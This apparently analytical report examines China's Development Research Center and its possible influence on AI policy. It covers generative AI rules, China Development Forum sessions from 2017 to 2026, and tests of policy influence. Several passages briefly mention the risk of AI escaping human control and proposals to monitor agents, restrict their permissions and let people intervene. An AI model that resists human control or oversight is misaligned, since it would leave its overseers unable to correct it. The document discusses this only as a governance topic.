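The change to the rule on training data probably mattered most to developers. A large model is trained on billions of pages, including novels, jokes, old news and mistakes. No company can guarantee that all of this is true, so the draft could have put every developer in breach from the first day. A developer can, however, meet a duty to improve the data by filtering out the worst of it and keeping a record of the work.

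The draft also required providers to assess a product's security and file it with the authorities before offering it to the public. The argument for strict checks at this stage is that a faulty model can reach millions of people before anyone corrects it. But a test before release cannot cover everything users will later ask, and the cost falls most heavily on small developers. The July text still required a security assessment for services able to shape public opinion or mobilize people, and providers still had to uphold "core socialist values".

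Kawashima attributes much of the draft's strictness to the agency that wrote it, which he links to the Party's propaganda system. He sees little sign of industrial policy in the draft's detailed rules, because they were strict even toward Chinese companies using Chinese data. The final text also carried the names of the planning, science, industry and education authorities. These agencies have more interest in the growth of AI and probably pressed for some of the changes.

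The DRC was not among the seven agencies, as expected of a body that cannot issue rules. There is no known comment by a DRC researcher on either version. The center could have advised one of the seven privately, but nothing public so far links it to the softer text.

### Risk levels and a general AI law

The July text described the government's approach as "inclusive and prudent", with supervision that varies by category and grade. The State Council used almost the same words in 2025, and at its October 2026 meeting it again called for different treatment by industry and level of risk. Such a system would let regulators examine a medical tool more closely than a program that writes advertisements. A general-purpose model is hard to classify because it can do both jobs. The 2025 Opinions do not define the grades or settle who pays when an AI system causes harm.

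A general AI law could settle such questions for all products at once. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023. Kawashima recounts that two groups of Chinese scholars then published drafts, one in August 2023 (revised in April 2024) and the other in March 2024. The 2025 Opinions are less definite and promise only to "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI".

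Events in 2022 and 2023 support both sides of this debate. Regulators approved rules on synthetic voices, faces and chatbots in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and Kawashima believes the new technology had already exposed gaps in them. Supporters of a general law can argue that rules for one product at a time will always be late. Supporters of separate measures can reply that the government had filled the gaps by July 2023, much faster than it could have passed or amended a national law.

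No signed DRC position is available on risk grades, liability, a general law or international rules. The government's policy on international rules is to make the United Nations the main channel for AI governance and to help developing countries build their own capacity.

The reported remarks by Zhang, Wang and Ma also do not mention the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. All three discussed AI in terms of growth, technology and investment, but they were speaking at business events, where loss of control might not have come up. The 2025 Opinions list opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic bias as safety risks, and call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They also call for AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable", but do not discuss how an AI system might come to resist human control.

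## The China Development Forum and the evidence of policy influence

Speakers at the China Development Forum have several times raised the loss of human control over AI, a subject missing from the reported remarks by Zhang, Wang and Ma. The DRC hosts the forum every March and its staff chaired the recent sessions on AI, but the speakers who raised the subject were guests. The forum is the most public part of the center's work on AI, and it is easy to mistake a guest's opinion for the center's own.

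### AI at the forum from 2017 to 2024

Companies that attend the forum can submit papers to it. In March 2017, McKinsey's global head Dominic Barton submitted *中国人工智能的未来之路* (2017) ("The road ahead for AI in China"). McKinsey's researchers estimated that machines could take over 51% of work activities in China, equal to the labor of 394 million full-time workers. This figure measured technical potential and was not a forecast of lost jobs. They also expected automation to add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to yearly economic growth. If the economy would otherwise have grown 6% a year, it would be about 8% to 14% larger after ten years than without automation.

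Barton recommended better data, wider use of AI in traditional industries, more specialists, retraining for workers, and agreement on law and ethics at home and abroad. He called China's opening of government data extremely limited and thought restrictions on cross-border data put the country at a disadvantage. He also suggested that China take the lead in founding an international regulator for AI. He believed machines that could fully imitate human thought were still decades away.

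In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, opened a forum session on AI development and governance, which the forum's newsletter summarizes in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). He said that large models had begun the move toward general AI, and he described government policy on research, industrial use and ethics, including the rules on generative AI and early work on an AI law. He warned that AI might surpass people in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests, and he urged all countries to keep it under human control. Because Wu was a serving official describing his own government's policy, his speech is good evidence of the official position in 2024.

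Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, explained why AI is hard to govern. The newsletter on his panel lists five difficulties:

- Technology changes faster than governments can write laws.
- Companies don't know what worries the government, and the government doesn't know what risks the technology brings. Xue called the worst cases "joint ignorance".
- Misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse is expensive.
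- Many international bodies have a stake in AI, and none has authority over the others.
- Rivalry between China and the United States gets in the way of cooperation that both need.

Xue recommended joint safety research, rules that regulators can revise quickly, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance and cooperation between the two countries. Revising rules quickly would help with the first difficulty. Self-regulation would do little to reduce joint ignorance unless companies also had to tell regulators what they found.

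Other speakers disagreed about how much countries could achieve together. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, saw little chance of agreement on a global framework promoted by the United Nations, according to the newsletter on the first panel. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua was more hopeful. He proposed labels on AI-generated digital people, a register linking every robot to a legally responsible person or company, and international "red lines" that developers must not cross.

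### Data and trust in 2025

The 2025 session was about spreading the benefits of AI. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration and one of the keynote speakers, described algorithms, computing power and data as an "innovation triangle", according to the newsletter *人工智能普惠包容发展专题研讨会* (2025). He promised documents on property rights in data and on a national data market, as well as a system for pricing the licensed use of public data.

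The historian Yuval Noah Harari said he often asks AI developers why they move so fast if the technology is dangerous. They usually say they would prefer to be careful, but their competitors would not slow down. When he then asks whether they could trust a superintelligent AI, the same people say yes. Harari called this a paradox, because people have had thousands of years to learn to trust one another and have very little experience with AI. He concluded that people need to build trust among themselves first if they want to keep control of AI.

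Harari's paradox depends on developers really trusting the systems they build. A developer could distrust both its rivals and its own AI and still race, believing that a rival's AI would be worse. Harari's remedy would still help, since an agreement that competitors could verify would remove the reason to hurry.

Later speakers returned to who gains and who loses from AI. Bill Thomas, the head of KPMG, said that about a third of the world's people were still offline. Zhang Hongjiang, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expected AI to hit white-collar work first and to put half of all jobs at risk of replacement by 2045, according to the newsletter on their panel.

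### Industry and human control in 2026

In 2026 the forum held two AI sessions on the same afternoon. The China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Industrial Application* (2026) reports that the DRC's Ma Mingjie co-chaired the session on industrial use with a virtual host called Xiao Zhi, a first for the forum. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, described a shift from AI that solves problems to AI that carries out tasks. He believed the AI Plus program needed suitable uses and data, large groups of companies built around AI, and rules in each field on which systems to allow.

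Christophe De Vusser, the head of the consulting firm Bain, said companies run many AI pilots but expand few of them because they often develop the technology first and then look for a use. He advised them to start with the most valuable part of the business and redesign it. Liu Liehong was more upbeat and expected China's AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan ($1.45 trillion) by 2030, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reported.

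Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology who now chairs the Chinese Society for Sustainable Development, made the strongest statement about control at the governance session. He wanted AI to support productivity, employment, low energy use and cooperation between people and machines, and to benefit the whole world. According to Zhao, Wu and Xu, he added that humans must define AI's future and that AI must not develop the ability to define humanity's. He called for resolutely preventing AI from acquiring capabilities beyond human control.

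Li went further than Wu had in 2024. Wu asked countries to keep AI under control, which they might do by monitoring systems and shutting down those that misbehave, whereas preventing a capability could require limits on what developers build. Li mentioned international cooperation and flexible governance, but the summary of his speech contains no test for a dangerous capability or limit on training. He also no longer held his government post, so his speech did not commit the ministry or the DRC.

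Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate and economist at the London School of Economics, proposed testing high-risk AI applications in a "sandbox", an idea from financial regulation in which companies try out a new product under supervision. These applications would undergo stress tests and a trial in a controlled setting, and could go on sale only after a regulator approved them. Low-risk applications would skip the sandbox, and a panel of technical, social and economic experts would assess new kinds of application. Pissarides thought that late regulation could allow irreversible harm, but that rules that stifled innovation would defeat their own purpose. He also wanted workers to have a say in how their employers use AI.

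A sandbox works best for a product that stays the same after approval. AI agents are harder to test because users keep giving them new tasks and tools. At the forum, Xue Lan cited a check of 3,984 add-on "skills" for the agent program OpenClaw, which found security problems in 36.8% of them. He wanted regulators to focus more on what agents do and less on the text they produce. Developers would restrict each agent's permissions, monitor it throughout and make sure people could trace its actions and step in.

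According to the newsletter on the second governance panel, Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of Nature, warned that private companies do most frontier AI research and that much of it is neither published nor peer reviewed. She wanted common international standards for scientific evaluation and safety. Li's goal depends on something like these standards, because a government cannot prevent a dangerous capability if only the developer knows it exists.

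### What the sessions reveal about the DRC

As host, the DRC helps decide which subjects officials and executives discuss, so the forum's programs are fair evidence of what it considers important or useful to discuss. By 2026 the subjects included industrial adoption, access to AI, jobs, agents and human control. The choice of subjects also follows government priorities. For example, the session on industrial use took place in the first year of a five-year plan that calls for fully carrying out AI Plus.

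The sessions reveal much less about the center's own opinions. Zhang Shunxi, a DRC vice-president, chaired the 2024 panels, and heads of DRC research units chaired those in 2025 and 2026. The newsletters name them as chairs but record none of their views. An organizer may also invite speakers because they are famous or disagree with the others.

The newsletters should be read with some caution, since the DRC's publisher writes them and CDRF checks them. They contain little criticism of Chinese policy, while Barton's paper, which his company wrote, contains a good deal. The speakers may have been polite to their hosts, or the editors may have left out sharper remarks.

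The background note in the 2024 newsletters described the forum as "serving central decision-making". The notes for 2025 and 2026 omit this phrase and emphasize dialogue. The change may only be presentational, and in the earlier phrase the organizers were describing their own event, so neither version is good evidence of influence.

### Testing the claim of influence

To show that the DRC influenced an AI policy, someone would need to establish that its advice came before the policy, that the advice was specific enough that officials were unlikely to have heard it from many other people, and that a document or participant links the two. In China, such a document could be a leader's written comment (*pishi*) on a report, although the comment may prove only that the leader read the report.

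The "AI+" strategy looks like the most influential recommendation in CDRF's 2018 jobs report, but officials were already promoting AI across the economy before the foundation recommended it. Yu and Li themselves list a 2016 government plan for AI under "Internet Plus" and a national AI development plan from 2017. The foundation did use the name years before the government added an AI Plus initiative to the premier's annual work report in March 2024 and issued detailed Opinions in August 2025.

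The recommendation was also very general. Yu and Li wanted AI to spread through production and daily life, but they set no targets and named no agency to do the work. Barton had recommended wider use of AI in traditional industries the year before. Their warnings about jobs were not unusual either, as Caixin Global's *AI May Worsen Structural Unemployment in China* (2018) pointed out when it compared the report with earlier gloomy estimates. No known document or participant links the report to the Opinions. The "AI+" recommendation therefore fails two of the three tests, and it passes the timing test only if the earlier plans are set aside.

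Their proposal for basic income trials in poor villages and declining mining towns was much more specific. If the government had adopted it, the similarity would have been hard to attribute to widely shared views. But neither Xinhua's Chinese outline of the October 2026 employment Opinions nor its *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) mentions such trials.

Among the DRC's own researchers, Zhang Wenkui is the clearest candidate for having influenced policy. In July 2026 he called for combining smart devices with AI agents. The State Council had set targets for both eleven months earlier, so his remark cannot have inspired those targets. It might have influenced a later measure, but the government was already encouraging devices and agents by then, and many companies had a commercial interest in that policy. No public document connects his remark to a later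 decision.

Similar wording at the forum and in a later policy can wrongly suggest that one influenced the other. Li Meng called for "employment-friendly" AI at the forum in March 2026, and the State Council's General Office issued Opinions on "employment-friendly development" in October. The timing seems plausible for influence, but the human resources ministry was already using the phrase at a briefing in January, according to the news site Huanqiu. Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reports that the ministry also announced a coming document on AI and jobs at that briefing. Some of the October document's content was older still, since the 2025 AI Plus Opinions had called for stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* (2026).

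Similarities between recommendations and later policy can also be misleading evidence of influence. The October Opinions give priority to AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). At the March forum, Zhu Qiuguo, who runs a robot company, had recommended robots for firefighting and other dangerous work. Yu and Li had found in 2018 that factories automated because they could not hire. Both resemble the policy, but almost any economist or robot maker would suggest the same thing.

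The forum's influence on CDRF is much easier to document. In his 2017 paper, Barton thanked the DRC, CDRF and Yu. In 2018, Yu and Li took their main estimate of displaced workers from McKinsey's paper for that year's forum, and cited Microsoft's paper for the same forum in their history of AI. These footnotes and acknowledgments show that company research reached the foundation, but no comparable record shows the foundation's research reaching the State Council.

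### Other advisers on AI

The State Council Research Office is more directly involved in writing policy than the DRC. It helps lead the drafting of the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement to the legislature, which included the AI Plus initiative in 2024. Senior staff have moved between the two bodies in both directions. Wang Mengkui directed the office until 1998 and then headed the DRC, while Chen Changsheng, a deputy director of the office, used to run the DRC's macroeconomic department. A DRC paper could reach the drafters through such contacts, though none of the center's AI proposals is known to have done so.

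The National Development and Reform Commission has more direct power than the DRC, which can only make recommendations. The commission coordinates AI Plus and has its own research centers, so it can commission a study and then act on it. But it also has programs to defend, and the DRC may find it easier to question those programs in private.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry, specializes in technical standards, testing and industry research. An official who wants to know whether a model meets a standard would probably ask the academy. The DRC is better suited to questions that cross ministries, such as how automation affects wages and pensions.

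The DRC's closest rival on jobs is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, mainly because of Cai Fang, a former vice-president of the academy who, according to Pekingnology, had the rank of a vice-minister. In a 2025 paper, Cai argued that law and policy should bring AI development into line with the government's employment-first strategy, and that saving labor is not the only way to raise productivity. He made this case more than a year before the October 2026 Opinions and in more detail than any published DRC article, but no document shows that the drafters used his work.

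Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has a clearer record of influence on AI rules and ethics than the DRC. Its head, Xue Lan, chaired the expert committee that issued China's AI governance principles in 2019, and Wu Zhaohui cited those principles at the 2024 forum as part of government policy. The DRC lacks a similar link from a named adviser to a published text that an official treats as policy.

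Scientists also advise leaders directly. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) records a lecture on AI and its social effects that Tan, a professor of computer vision, gave to the standing committee of the national legislature. The lecture shows that Tan had access to the legislators but doesn't show that they changed their minds. Still, no comparable public record exists of a DRC researcher briefing national leaders on AI.

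### Influence or explanation

Outside scholars have written more about the role of Chinese think tanks in economic reform than about the DRC's role in AI. Jane Hayward argues against making independence the key test of these think tanks. Her argument supports taking their influence seriously, since a body inside the state can still influence policy. The DRC has a formal duty to advise the country's top leaders, and former DRC staff work in the offices that write policy. Because the DRC rarely publishes its internal reports, outsiders would find few traces of its influence even if it were considerable.

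This last argument explains why evidence of influence might be missing, but it is not itself evidence, because a center that leaders ignored would also leave few public traces. Where dates are available, the government usually moved first. Cai opens his 2025 paper by quoting Xi Jinping's instructions to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The AI Plus Opinions called for the same three things later that year. An expert may have suggested them to Xi, but Cai presents them as the leadership's position and bases his own proposals on them.

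Experts also explain policies after the government has adopted them. On 27 August 2025, the day after the AI Plus Opinions came out, People's Daily carried an article on AI by Zhang and Huo (2025). Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor, had proposed red lines at the 2024 forum, and Huo Fupeng runs an innovation center at the National Development and Reform Commission. Either may have advised on the Opinions earlier, but an article published a day later does not show that they did. Likewise, DRC commentary on an adopted policy does not show that the DRC influenced it, because interpreting policy is one of the DRC's official duties.

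Explaining a policy can still affect how it works. The AI Plus Opinions do not specify how to measure progress toward their 70% target for devices and agents. If an adviser persuaded ministries to count only people who regularly use an agent, phone makers would have to build agents that people want. The DRC could have influence at this stage, though no public record shows that it has advised on how to measure progress.
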